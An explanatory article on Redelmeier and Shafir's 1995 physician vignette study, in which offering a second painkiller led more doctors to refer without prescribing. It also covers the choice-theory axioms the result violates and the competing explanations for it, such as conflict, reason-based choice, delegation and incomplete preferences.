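# Redelmeier and Shafir's physician vignette: when a second drug option leads doctors to prescribe neither

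## The 1995 study: the patient, the options and the results

In *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives* (1995), Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir reported that family physicians were less likely to start a patient on a new painkiller when two painkillers were available than when only one was. The share who started one fell from 72% with one drug available to 53% with two, although the first drug was still available and unchanged.

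Redelmeier, a physician, and Shafir, a psychologist, published their paper in January 1995 in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. Redelmeier was then a professor of medicine at the University of Toronto and was spending the year in Stanford's psychology department, according to Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*. He worked there with Amos Tversky, a psychologist who had helped research the same pattern of choice earlier. Shafir was at Princeton, and was still a professor there when he told Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' *Research & Policy Briefs* (2021) that he and Redelmeier often discuss how to illustrate their findings in medicine, if possible among experts.

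Psychologists had already observed the pattern in college students. In their 1995 study, Redelmeier and Shafir wanted to know whether people who make difficult decisions for a living showed it too. Redelmeier also had a practical worry, because by his count doctors at the time could choose among 13 medicines for Parkinson's disease, 31 for chronic bronchitis and 91 for high blood pressure. If a longer list makes a doctor more likely to prescribe nothing new, adding a good drug to the list has a drawback that would not show up in a trial of the drug itself.

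The paper became a standard reference. Collins (2025), in *More options, more action*, calls it a classic and counted 622 citations by November 2025.

### How the survey worked

Redelmeier and Shafir mailed their participants vignettes, which are short written cases that end by asking the reader what to do, and recorded each participant's recommendation. Altinger, Maher and colleagues also used vignettes in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (2025). They acknowledge that such cases cannot reproduce the full complexity of a real consultation, but defend the method because it lets researchers change one feature of a decision while holding the rest constant, and because it puts no patient at risk.

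Redelmeier and Shafir varied the choice set, the list of options from which a person must choose. They wrote each case in two versions, one with two options and one with the same two plus a third. The text was otherwise identical, and each participant received one version at random. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in experience, caution and fondness for particular drugs. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the third option is the likely cause.

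Each participant saw only one version of a case, so the evidence is a difference between two similar groups in the share who chose a given option. The study did not observe any individual doctor changing his or her mind.

Three groups took part:

- 287 members of the Ontario College of Family Physicians, a response rate of 77%
- 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons affiliated with the North American Symptomatic Carotid Endarterectomy Trial, a large study of surgery on the arteries of the neck (84%)
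- 41 members of Ontario's provincial parliament (32%)

The two medical groups answered at high rates for a mailed survey. The politicians did not, and roughly two out of three never replied.

### The patient with the painful hip

The family physicians read about a patient with chronic pain in the right hip from osteoarthritis, a disease in which a joint's cartilage wears away. As the behavioral economist Dan Ariely (2008) recounts the case in *Are We In Control Of Our Own Decisions?*, the patient is a 67-year-old farmer whose doctor has tried medication without success and decided to refer him to a specialist about hip replacement surgery. The doctor then discovers an option the patient has not yet tried.

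In the basic version, the patient has not tried ibuprofen. It is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), a class of painkiller that doctors often use for arthritis. The physician can refer the patient without starting a new drug, or refer him and start ibuprofen. In the expanded version, the patient has also not tried piroxicam, another NSAID, and the physician has the third option of referring him and starting piroxicam.

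| Option | Basic version | Expanded version |
|---|---|---|
| Refer, with no new drug ("referral only") | 28% | 47% |
| Refer and start ibuprofen | 72% | 53% for the two drugs together |
| Refer and start piroxicam | not an option | (within the 53%) |

Referral only is the default option in this case because the referral is already under way and will go ahead if the physician does nothing further.

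The share of physicians who chose only referral rose by 19 percentage points, from 28% to 47%. Redelmeier and Shafir report P < .005, which means that if the second drug made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 200 such surveys. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. If the sample was split equally, about 143 physicians answered each version, and the gap amounts to some 27 people. A 95% confidence interval based on those numbers runs from about 8 to about 30 percentage points.

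Because the groups were alike on average, about 72% of the physicians who read the expanded version would presumably have started ibuprofen if piroxicam had not been an option. Adding piroxicam therefore led roughly one in five of the whole group to prescribe neither drug when they would otherwise have prescribed ibuprofen. A preference for piroxicam cannot explain this, since a physician who preferred it could have started it. The result breaks regularity, the rule that adding an option cannot raise the share of people who choose an option already in the set.

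Redelmeier and Shafir attributed some physicians' decision to start neither drug to the difficulty of choosing between the two. They introduced this explanation with the word "apparently", and the caution is fair because the survey measured what physicians recommended but not how hard they found the decision. They inferred the difficulty from the pattern of answers.

The figures also do not show which group treated the patient better. Adding an NSAID while he waits for the specialist is defensible, and so is sparing him another drug when earlier ones have failed. The prescribing rate may have been too high at 72% or too low at 53%. The study found inconsistency between similar doctors, who gave different advice about the same patient depending on whether a second, similar drug was on the list.

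### Carotid surgery and hospital closures

The neurologists and neurosurgeons read a different vignette, about surgery on the carotid arteries, which carry blood through the neck to the brain. Surgeons can operate on a narrowed carotid artery to lower the risk of a stroke. In the vignette, several patients are waiting for this surgery during a temporary shortage of operating rooms, and the doctor has to set the order. Half of the respondents chose between two alternatives and half among three.

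The legislators' case was about health spending and whether to close a hospital. Some legislators considered one hospital for closure, and others considered two. Stanford University News Service reported that those considering two were more likely to close none.

Redelmeier and Shafir's abstract gives percentages only for the osteoarthritis case and describes the other results as "similar discrepancies". Even an exact percentage for the legislators would be weak evidence, because 41 people in two groups means about 20 in each, and one person's choice changes a group's share by about five percentage points. Redelmeier nevertheless suggested that the many competing proposals before the US Congress in 1994 may have been one reason health care reform failed that year. This is a conjecture, and the failure has many other possible causes.

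The surgery case is more informative, and not only because it had the most respondents. In the osteoarthritis case, referral only is the default, which leaves things as they are, and it is also the only option without a new drug. Either feature might attract a physician who cannot decide between the drugs. Keeping every hospital open is likewise both the default and the odd one out, so neither case can show which feature attracts people.

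A choice about which patient goes first has no default of that kind, because somebody must have the next operating slot and no patient holds it already. If adding a third patient still makes doctors more likely to choose one of the original two, attachment to the status quo cannot be the reason. Doctors might instead be avoiding a choice between similar patients. As an invented example, suppose the added patient is close in age and symptoms to one of the original two, while the other original patient differs from both. A surgeon who sees no good reason to put either of the similar patients ahead of the other can avoid choosing between them by operating on the dissimilar patient first.

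This is why Redelmeier and Shafir worded their conclusion more broadly than most later summaries do. They wrote that additional options can make a decision harder and so increase the tendency "to choose a distinctive option or maintain the status quo". Summaries that mention only a status quo bias omit the tendency to choose a distinctive option, which the surgery case supports.

### How the case changed in the retelling

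Many people know the vignette from a TED talk by Ariely, the author of *Predictably Irrational*. The talk has about 8.4 million views on TED's website. In his version, the physicians must either let the patient go ahead with a hip replacement or "pull him back" and try a drug. Most pull him back when there is one untried drug, but the majority let him go to surgery when there are two.

Every option in both versions included the referral, as Altinger and colleagues also point out, so the physicians were deciding only whether the patient should also take a new painkiller. They could not call off the referral in favor of ibuprofen, and none of them sent him to surgery because there were too many drugs to consider. A referral is only a step toward a possible operation. Ariely's "majority" is also wrong, because 47% chose referral alone in the expanded version and the other 53% still started a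 drug.

Altinger and colleagues consider the referral in every option a flaw in the original design that could have confounded the results. It may well have mattered, since a physician who knows that a specialist will soon see the patient has an easy reason not to prescribe a drug. But both versions included the referral, so it cannot by itself explain the difference between them. At most, it made referral alone an easier choice once choosing between the drugs became difficult.

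"Neither" in this study means neither of the new drugs, so it is also a mistake to say that the second drug led doctors to give no treatment. Psychologists often class the result as choice deferral, a term that covers both putting off a decision and declining all the new options. Only the second sense clearly applies here, since the physician has already made the larger decision, to refer the patient.

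The percentages are also easy to mix up, because the paper reports the share of physicians who started a drug, while its argument concerns the share who did not. In *JAMA Forum*, a post on the site The Incidental Economist, the blogger afrakt lists the options correctly but gives 72% as the share choosing surgical referral alone, when that was the share who added ibuprofen. Altinger and colleagues, who rebuilt the vignette for a new trial, report that 47% of the original physicians chose a drug when there was one and 28% when there were two. Those are the shares who chose referral only, with the versions swapped. This error doesn't change the size or direction of the 19-point gap, but it makes prescribing look like a minority choice in both versions, when more than half of the physicians prescribed in each.

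### The authors' limits and their advice

Redelmeier and Shafir claimed less than many who cite them, describing the psychological factors as "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions". Some cases are straightforward, and physicians rarely decide alone, since they can consult colleagues, patients and the medical literature. A mailed vignette removes most of that support, so the 19-point gap in the study may not be the same size in a clinic.

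Redelmeier and Shafir expected the problem under narrower conditions: when the alternatives conflict, the uncertainty is large, or the consequences reach far into the future. Even for this patient, the effect has been hard to replicate. *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias* (Roswarski and Murray, 2006) found no overall difference between offering one drug and offering two, and Altinger and colleagues found the opposite of the 1995 result.

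Redelmeier advised doctors who have reached a first choice to identify their second choice and verify that the first really is more attractive. In the expanded version, a physician inclined toward referral alone might name ibuprofen as the second choice. The physician would then consider whether this patient is better off with a referral alone or with a referral and ibuprofen, which is the question in the basic version, where 72% added the drug. A physician who still prefers referral alone after that comparison has a reason for it that does not depend on the difficulty of choosing between ibuprofen and piroxicam. Although the survey did not test whether this check works, the check takes very little effort and does not require anyone to shorten the list of drugs.

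## Regularity: the rule that the result breaks

Under regularity, a new option cannot raise the share of an old one. Write P(x; A) for the share of people who choose option x when A is their choice set. If x is in A, and B contains everything in A and perhaps more, then regularity requires that

P(x; A) ≥ P(x; B)

In the osteoarthritis case, x is referral only, A is the two options in the basic version, and B is the three options in the expanded version. In the 1995 study, 28% of physicians chose referral only from A, so under regularity no more than 28% should choose it from B, but 47% did.

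The limit applies in one direction only, so the opposite result, which Altinger and colleagues found, breaks no rule.

Dasgupta and Pattanaik (2004), in *‘Regular’ Choice and the Weak Axiom of Stochastic Revealed Preference*, call regularity "arguably the weakest and intuitively most plausible rationality condition" in the literature. Most standard models of choice satisfy it, according to *Do You Have My Size In Stock?* (2026), a paper on which products a shop should carry. A violation of regularity therefore counts against more theories than a violation of a stricter rule would.

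### Why fixed rankings imply the rule

Value maximization means giving each option a fixed value and choosing the one with the highest value from any choice set. A physician who chooses this way has a ranking of the options that stays the same whichever of them are available. Leaving ties aside, three options allow six rankings:

- Two rankings have referral only at the top. Physicians with either of these choose referral only in both versions.
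- One ranking has piroxicam first, referral only second and ibuprofen last. Physicians with this ranking choose referral only in the basic version and piroxicam in the expanded version.
- The remaining three have ibuprofen above referral only. Physicians with any of these start a drug in both versions.

If physicians have fixed rankings of the options, making piroxicam available will not lead any of them to switch to referral without a drug, and it may lead some to switch away from it. This is true however many physicians hold each ranking, so differences of opinion among them cannot explain the 1995 result.

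Differences of opinion can explain many oddities in group data, but not a violation of regularity. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives the example of three equal groups who rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of these people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the population's preferences seem circular even though each member's are consistent. Regularity is different because an option's share in a group is a weighted average of the members' chances of choosing it. If no member becomes more likely to choose the option when the set grows, its share cannot rise.

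Supposing that each physician wavers does not explain the result either. Random utility models allow a person's ranking to vary by chance, so the same physician might rank "referral only" below ibuprofen on Monday and above it on Tuesday. The approach goes back to Block and Marschak's *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959). As long as the chance of each ranking does not depend on which options are available, the argument above still works, with occasions in place of people. Whenever "referral only" would beat both drugs, it would also beat ibuprofen alone. Caliari and Petri's *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) accordingly describes regularity as a necessary condition of random utility models. If a population's choices violate regularity, no random utility model fits them, whatever mix of tastes it assumes.

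For a single person whose choices involve no chance, the counterpart of regularity is property alpha, which the statistician Herman Chernoff introduced and the economist Amartya Sen later named. It requires that a person who chooses an option from a set also choose it from any subset that contains it. A physician who chooses "referral only" from the three options must also choose it when piroxicam is removed. Dasgupta and Pattanaik point out that the two conditions coincide when every probability is 0 or 1. If P(x; B) is 1, regularity forces P(x; A) to be 1 as well.

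Many writers call property alpha "independence of irrelevant alternatives". The name causes confusion, because others use it for a much stronger rule about proportions.

### Luce's axiom and the size of the violation

The stronger rule is the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. In Luce's model each option has a positive number v, and the probability of choosing an option is its own number divided by the sum of the numbers in the choice set:

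P(x; A) = v(x) / (sum of v over all options in A)

The ratio between two options' shares then stays the same whatever else is available, so a new option takes from the old ones in proportion to their shares.

The basic version gives a value of 72 to ibuprofen and 28 to referral only. Suppose physicians find piroxicam as attractive as ibuprofen, so it also has a value of 72. The total is now 172. Luce's model predicts that 28/172, or about 16%, will choose referral only, and that about 42% will choose each drug. Referral only and ibuprofen have both lost share, but their ratio is still 28 to 72.

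Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer credit the economist Gérard Debreu with a well-known objection to this kind of prediction. Suppose that travelers split evenly between a train and a yellow bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that they like just as much. Luce's model predicts that the train's share will fall from a half to a third. But someone who prefers the train to a yellow bus is unlikely to give it up for a red one. If color does not matter, the train keeps its half and the buses get a quarter each.

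Ibuprofen and piroxicam are both NSAIDs, so physicians might treat them like the two buses. In that case, 28% would still choose referral only, and the other 72% would split between the two drugs.

| Assumption about the expanded version | Referral only | Either drug |
|---|---|---|
| Luce's axiom, with the drugs equally attractive | 16% | 84% |
| The drugs are duplicates | 28% | 72% |
| Regularity and nothing more | 0% to 28% | 72% to 100% |
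| Result of the 1995 study | 47% | 53% |

Regularity allows such a wide range because it doesn't depend on how attractive piroxicam is or how much it resembles ibuprofen. The share of physicians choosing referral only would fall to zero if they all liked piroxicam best, and would stay at its maximum of 28% if none of them wanted it.

Dasgupta and Pattanaik discuss a related condition, the weak axiom of stochastic revealed preference, under which the old options can lose no more of the choices than the new ones gain. It is equivalent to regularity when the model covers every possible choice set. In the vignette, it means that ibuprofen's share can fall by no more than the share piroxicam gains, so at least 72% of physicians should prescribe one of the two drugs, but only 53% did.

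### What the gap implies about individual physicians

The study observed nobody breaking property alpha, but it supports an estimate of how many physicians would have done so. Because Redelmeier and Shafir assigned the versions at random, each group's answers estimate what all the physicians would have said to that version. Every physician then belongs in one of four cells, according to the answers he or she would have given to the two versions:

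| | Expanded version: referral only | Expanded version: a drug |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic version: referral only** | a | c |
| **Basic version: ibuprofen** | b | d |

In the basic version 28% chose referral only, so a + c = 28. In the expanded version 47% did, so a + b = 47. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives b − c = 19, or b = 19 + c.

The physicians in cell b would start ibuprofen when it is the only new drug, but neither drug when piroxicam is also available. No fixed ranking of the options produces both answers. Since c cannot be negative, b is at least 19%.

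The true figure may well be higher, because c can be above zero even when physicians are consistent. A physician who likes piroxicam but considers ibuprofen worse than no new drug belongs in cell c. If 5% were like that, b would have to be 24% to produce the same results. The percentages alone allow b to be as high as 47%, which would happen if nobody chose referral only in both versions.

The figure of 19% is itself an estimate from a sample. If about 143 physicians answered each version, the standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary from sample to sample, is about 5.6 percentage points:

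√(0.28 × 0.72 / 143 + 0.47 × 0.53 / 143) ≈ 0.056

That standard error gives the 95% interval of 8 to 30 points, so the data are compatible with a minimum of 8% in cell b. The calculation also assumes that the version physicians received did not affect whether they replied, and 23% did not reply.

### The attraction effect

Luce remarked in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had yet contradicted. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) quoted the remark in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* and then reported an experiment that contradicted regularity.

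Huber and colleagues asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic films and television sets, describing each option by two attributes. One choice was between a six-pack of beer at $1.80 with a quality rating of 50 and another at $2.60 with a rating of 70, so neither was better in both respects. They then added a decoy, such as a beer at $1.80 with a rating of 40. This is a dominated option, because it costs the same as the first beer and has a lower rating. The second beer does not dominate the decoy, because it costs more.

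Almost nobody chose the decoys, but adding one raised the dominating option's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points. The average gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets. The effect was weaker within individuals. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the dominating options' share fell from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers.

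Researchers call this the attraction effect, and it also occurs when doctors choose drugs. In *Are More Options Always Better?* (1999), Schwartz and Chapman asked 40 internal medicine residents to choose the most appropriate medication in three cases: depression, sinusitis and vaginitis. Some versions offered two drugs. Others added a third that was inferior in every way to one of the two but not to the other. The residents were more likely to choose the drug that was superior to the third when the third was on the list. The study is too small to give a good estimate of the size of the effect.

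A far larger experiment found the same pattern when clinicians chose between patients. In *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025) asked 1,256 clinicians which COVID-19 patient should get the only ventilator. Patient A had a 25% chance of survival and a life expectancy of 11 years, and patient B had 21% and 15 years. When these were the only two patients, 37% of the clinicians chose B. Adding a third patient with a 16% chance and 13 years, both lower than B's, raised B's share to 45%.

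The attraction effect depends heavily on how researchers present the options. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies in which people could see or experience at least one attribute instead of reading it as a number. They found the effect only with numerical descriptions. The beers and the ventilator patients were both described with numbers.

In all these experiments, the added option helps the rival it resembles. A decoy is similar to the option that dominates it but slightly worse, which gives people a reason to choose that option, as *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) proposed. Piroxicam had the opposite effect in the 1995 study. It resembles ibuprofen, but more physicians chose referral only, which it does not resemble. Piroxicam was also a reasonable choice itself, so it gave physicians no comparable reason to choose ibuprofen.

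Heydari and colleagues describe the 1995 study as demonstrating the similarity effect and status quo bias. In the similarity effect, a new option takes share mainly from the options most like it, as the red bus does from the yellow one. This effect alone cannot produce the result, since even two identical drugs would leave the share of doctors who refer without prescribing at 28%.

### Whether a violation is a mistake

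Some people break regularity for good reasons. Huber and colleagues repeat two examples from the psychologists Ruth Corbin and A. Marley. In one, a woman in a small town is choosing between two hats and does not want to meet anyone wearing the same hat as hers. If the shop has a duplicate of the first hat, she becomes more likely to buy the second. In the other, a diner never orders the most expensive dish on the menu. If the restaurant adds a more expensive dish, the diner may order the one that used to be the most expensive. Both have stable aims, but the value they place on an option depends on what else is available.

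A violation can also come from choosing more carefully. Caliari and Petri study people who first shortlist the options that seem good enough and then pick from the shortlist partly by chance. Suppose someone shortlists two options and picks the better one 60% of the time. If adding a third option makes this person stricter, so that only the better one stays on the shortlist, they will pick it 100% of the time. That breaks regularity but leaves the person better off. Caliari and Petri therefore reserve the term "choice overload" for violations that leave people worse off.

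Redelmeier and Shafir called their result a cognitive bias. Calling it a bias assumes that the availability of piroxicam does not affect whether ibuprofen is worth starting, which is plausible, since ibuprofen would have the same benefits and harms for this patient either way. On that assumption, a physician in cell b gives the worse answer to one of the two versions, but the percentages do not show whether the second drug caused a mistake or prevented one. If referral only and ibuprofen are about equally good for the patient, the physician's inconsistency does him almost no harm.

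## Why a second good option might lead people to choose neither

Redelmeier and Shafir based their explanation on a theory from *Choice under Conflict* (1992), which Shafir wrote with Tversky. The theory is that people are more likely to put off a choice, look for more options or keep the default when the options conflict, meaning that each is better than the other in some respect. Tversky and Shafir supported the theory with several experiments.

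Conflict between options should make no difference to someone who maximizes value. As Shafir (2003) argues in *Context, conflict, weights, and identities*, the choice is easy if one option is worth much more than the other, and if they are worth about the same, it matters little which one the person picks.

Tversky and Shafir held that the difficulty of a choice also depends on how the options compare. Suppose a traveler likes Paris and Rome about equally and cannot decide between free trips to the two cities. If the choice were between a trip to Rome and the same trip with a free drink, the traveler would easily choose the one with the drink. The options are close in value in both cases, but only the choice between Paris and Rome involves conflict. Adding the drink to the Rome trip probably wouldn't settle the choice between Rome and Paris, although it should if the traveler valued the two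 trips exactly equally.

### Paying for another gamble

Tversky and Shafir tested the theory with pairs of gambles and pairs of student apartments. In the gamble version, participants first read a list of 12 gambles. They then saw two and could either choose one or pay $1 to add a third, drawn at random from the list. They played the gamble they chose for real money, minus the $1 if they had paid it.

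| Pair | First gamble | Second gamble | Asked for another, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 65% chance of $15 | 30% chance of $35 | 64% |
| Dominance | 65% chance of $15 | 65% chance of $14 | 40% |

In the second pair, the $15 gamble is plainly better. In the first pair, one gamble offers better odds and the other a bigger prize, and their average payoffs are close, at $9.75 and $10.50.

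Someone who maximizes value pays for another gamble only if the chance of getting a better one is worth more than the fee. The $15 gamble is in both pairs, so the best gamble in the conflicting pair is at least as good as the best in the other pair. Anyone who would pay when the gambles conflict should therefore also pay when one dominates. The share who paid should then have been no higher under conflict, but it was 24 percentage points higher.

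The list of 12 is important to the design because participants had already read it and so could learn nothing from the pair in front of them about what else they might get.

Participants could take one of two apartments, which differed in monthly rent and distance from campus, or keep searching at some cost. The same logic applies as with the gambles, but the apartment choice was hypothetical, so the gambles are better evidence.

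### CD players and pens

Another experiment changed the number of options, as the physician study later did. Participants imagined that they were thinking of buying a CD player and passed a shop holding a one-day sale. One group could buy a popular Sony at a bargain price or wait. A second group could also buy a more expensive, more sophisticated Aiwa. A third group saw the Sony beside a clearly worse player. UXmatters' *The Nature of Choice Sets and Their Affect on Decision Making* (2011) repeats the percentages for the first two groups.

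| Players on sale | Would buy one | Would wait |
|---|---|---|
| Sony | 66% | 34% |
| Sony and a good rival | 54% (27% each) | 46% |
| Sony and a dominated player | 76% | 24% |

The rise from 34% to 46% breaks regularity in the same way as the physicians' answers did. Adding a second player is not enough to produce this effect, because the third group also had two players to choose from and fewer people waited. If people had simply disliked comparing two products, waiting should have risen in both groups that were offered two players.

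But the result with the dominated player does not rule out a sensible reason for waiting. A shopper who sees two good bargains might conclude that good bargains are common and keep looking, while one who sees the Sony beside a poor player might conclude that the Sony is unusually good value. *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (Dhar, 1997) describes economic models of search in which buyers learn about the market from the products they see. Such models could produce the results in all three rows of the table even if buyers felt no conflict.

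The experiment with pens gave students no chance to wait and learn more. Eighty students filled in a questionnaire for $1.50. Half could then exchange the money for a metal Zebra pen. The others could exchange it for either the Zebra or a pair of plastic Pilot pens. The experimenters showed the students the pens and told them that each prize normally cost just over $2. The share of students who kept the money was 25% when the Zebra was the only prize and 53% when there were two prizes.

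Students who kept the $1.50 had no chance to reconsider or get a better offer later, so the value of further search cannot explain the difference. Their choice was also real rather than hypothetical. The study's weakness is its small sample. With 40 students in each group, the gap of 28 percentage points amounts to about 11 people, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 8 to 48 points.

### Reasons for a choice

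Conflict explains why choosing between two drugs is hard, but not why a physician would prescribe neither instead of tossing a coin. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) help explain this in *Reason-based choice*, where they proposed that people look for reasons that resolve the conflict and justify the choice "to themselves and to others".

A physician can easily justify starting ibuprofen rather than no drug, because the patient is in pain and has not tried it. Justifying ibuprofen over piroxicam is harder. Patients take piroxicam once a day and ibuprofen several times, but piroxicam is harder on the stomach. A physician who considers both facts important has an argument for each drug but no decisive argument for either. Referring the patient without starting a drug needs no new argument, because the physician has already decided to refer.

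Shafir argues that people usually need more justification to leave the status quo than to keep it. His example is car insurance in two American states that offered drivers lower premiums if they gave up part of their right to sue. In New Jersey, where the limited right was the default, about 20% of drivers acquired the full right. In Pennsylvania, where the full right was the default, about 75% kept it. Defaults evidently matter a good deal, but the comparison does not test whether conflict between options makes them matter more.

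Reason-based choice also fits the result with the dominated CD player better than conflict alone does. When a worse player was offered alongside the Sony, the share of shoppers who chose to wait fell from 34% to 24%. Adding the worse player cannot have reduced conflict between players, because there was none when the Sony was the only one offered, but it can give shoppers a reason to buy the Sony.

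Dhar disputed the role of trade-offs. He asked 190 students about buying speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and an electric shaver. When he added a second product about as attractive as the first, the share who declined to choose rose by 12 percentage points. If trade-offs were the cause, the rise should have been larger when the products differed on four features than on two, but he found no significant difference. He concluded that people hesitate when options are close in overall attractiveness, because a small advantage might disappear on further thought. The effect was weaker among students who had first practiced making trade-offs in terms of money.

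Dhar's version arguably suits the physician vignette better, because ibuprofen and piroxicam are similar and, on some older accounts, similar options should produce little conflict. But closeness can't be the whole cause, since a trip to Rome and the same trip with a drink are very close and the choice between them is easy.

### Information from the second drug

An added option can change a sensible person's mind by providing information. Shafir accepts this, and says regularity applies only when the added options provide no new information.

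The physicians in the 1995 study presumably knew that piroxicam existed, so all they could learn from its mention in the expanded version was that the patient had not tried it. Physicians who read the basic version might have assumed that he had tried it and that it had failed. Those who read the expanded version would then think that fewer drugs had failed, which would make another NSAID look more promising and should increase prescribing.

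Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may also treat the number of NSAIDs on a list as an implicit recommendation to choose one, which would increase prescribing. They cite an experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues, in which physicians were 11 percentage points less likely to choose aggressive treatments when those treatments shared a single line and the preferred treatments each had their own. This might explain why Altinger and colleagues found more prescribing with a longer list, but it makes the 1995 result harder to explain.

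Information could explain the 1995 result only if learning about the second drug gave physicians a reason not to prescribe either one. One possible but strained explanation is that physicians took two untried drugs as a sign that the earlier treatment was haphazard and wanted the specialist to start afresh.

### Leaving the drug to the specialist

Delegation is a more serious alternative explanation. Every option includes a referral, so a physician who starts neither drug may be leaving the choice between them to someone better qualified.

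Prescribing neither drug can be rational, as an invented example shows. Suppose one drug is worth 10 points to the patient and the other 4. The physician has no idea which is better, but the specialist can tell, and waiting for the specialist takes away 2 points.

- In the basic version, starting ibuprofen now is worth 7 on average. If the physician waits, the specialist has only ibuprofen to prescribe, so the average is 5. The physician should start it.
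- In the expanded version, starting either drug now is still worth 7 on average. If the physician waits, the specialist picks the better drug, which is worth 8 after the cost of the delay. The physician should start neither.

This physician maximizes value in both versions and still produces the pattern that Redelmeier and Shafir called a bias, because "referral only" means something different in each. It leaves the specialist to decide whether to prescribe a drug and, when there are two, which one. Regularity assumes that the option is the same in both versions.

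This explanation depends on physicians expecting the specialist to manage the painkillers, but a surgeon assessing a hip might not manage them. It also doesn't explain the students' choices about pens, since no expert was going to choose a pen for them later.

### Incomplete preferences

The explanations so far assume that a physician could rank the two drugs with enough effort or expertise. Some economists instead allow preferences to be incomplete, meaning that for at least one pair of options, a person neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. In *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, Georgios Gerasimou (2018) models incomplete preferences as one of three reasons for deferring a choice, along with unattractive options and too many options to handle.

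Under his rule for incomplete preferences, a person chooses an option only if it is at least as good as every other option on offer, and otherwise defers the choice. Applying the rule to the vignette also requires that the drug be better than no new drug.

In the basic version, a physician starts ibuprofen if it seems better than no new drug, as it did to 72% of physicians. In the expanded version, ibuprofen must also seem at least as good as piroxicam. A physician who prefers one of the drugs starts that one, and a physician who is indifferent can start either, because each is at least as good as the other. A physician who cannot rank them starts neither. If the same 72% considered both drugs better than nothing and the other 28% considered neither better, the 19-point drop in prescribing means that about a quarter of the 72% could not rank the drugs.

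The choices of drug are consistent under this rule. If ibuprofen is at least as good as every other drug on a list, it still is after some of the others are removed, so a physician who starts it when piroxicam is available will also start it when piroxicam is not. The rule violates regularity only in the choice of neither drug.

Some experimental evidence supports the rule. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) let people defer choices and found that the rule explained their behavior better than the standard model of rational choice. An experimenter can also separate indecision from indifference by charging for deferral, because an indifferent person has no reason to pay for it. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) describes such an experiment, in which participants faced 75 choices among lotteries and could answer "I'm not choosing now". If a deferred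 choice was selected for payment, the participant had to make it at the end, and deferring carried a cost.

The rule is all or nothing: a person can either rank two options or not. Gerasimou's *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option* (2020), which cites the physician study as an example, makes it a matter of degree by modifying Luce's model. Each option a has a value u(a), and the probability of choosing it from the set A is

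P(a; A) = (u(a) / sum of u over all options in A)^p

where p is at least 1. When p is 1, this is Luce's model and nobody defers. When p is larger, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of deferring. If p is 2, for example, a person behaves as if they evaluated the options twice and acted only when the same one won both times. With two equally good options, each wins twice with probability 1/4, so the person defers half the time. If one option has nine times the value of the other, the probabilities are 81% and 1%, and the person defers only 18% of the time.

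To fit the 1995 result, suppose again that 72% of physicians would accept either drug and the rest neither, and that the drugs are equally attractive. In the expanded version, 53/72 of those who would accept a drug, or about 74%, start one. Setting 2 × (1/2)^p equal to 53/72 gives a p of about 1.44, so a moderate amount of hesitation would be enough to produce the result. But with only two percentages to fit, some value of p was bound to work, so the fit is not evidence for the model.

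Gerasimou's models also fit the result for the dominated CD player poorly. Under the all-or-nothing rule, adding a worse player should leave the share who wait at 34%. In the modified Luce model, nobody defers when there is only one option, so adding a second can only increase deferral. If the fall to 24% was more than chance, neither model explains it, but reason-based choice might.

Gerasimou's newer model is also limited here because he intends it for cases in which choosing nothing is an empty option, which he distinguishes from keeping a status quo that people can compare with the alternatives. Referral only is a treatment plan with its own merits, so it is at least partly a status quo.

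### Running out of time

A physician who could eventually rank the drugs might give up before doing so. Bhatia and Mullett (2016), in *The dynamics of deferred decision*, build on models in which a person's attention moves among the features of the options, and support for each option builds up unevenly. The person chooses the first option whose support reaches a threshold. Bhatia and Mullett add a time limit, and the person defers if no option has reached the threshold by then.

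When ibuprofen is the only drug being considered, support for it builds without competition. Adding a similar drug slows this process, because each feature that favors one drug holds back support for the other. The time limit is then more likely to arrive before either drug has enough support to be chosen.

Bhatia and Mullett showed that a model of this kind reproduces eight known findings about deferral. One of these, originally from Dhar and Sherman (1996), is that people defer more when the options share their good features and differ in their bad ones than when they share the bad and differ in the good. The two NSAIDs in the vignette are close to the first case, because they offer much the same pain relief and differ partly in their side effects.

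The model also predicts a relationship between how long people take to decide and how often they defer. Bhatia and Mullett found this relationship when they had the same people make choices with and without the option to defer. Nobody can check this for the 1995 physicians, because they answered a mailed survey that didn't record decision times.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

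Small changes to the vignette would give different results depending on which explanation is right.

| Explanation | Change to the vignette | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reason-based choice | Add a drug that is plainly worse than ibuprofen, in place of piroxicam | More than 72% start a drug |
| Information | Tell both groups that the patient has tried neither drug, but tell one group that piroxicam is out of stock | The gap between the groups disappears |
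| Delegation | State that the specialist will not prescribe painkillers | The gap disappears |
| Incomplete preferences | Make ibuprofen slightly cheaper | Almost nobody who started neither drug changes their answer |
| Time limit | Ask physicians to think for longer before they answer | The gap shrinks |

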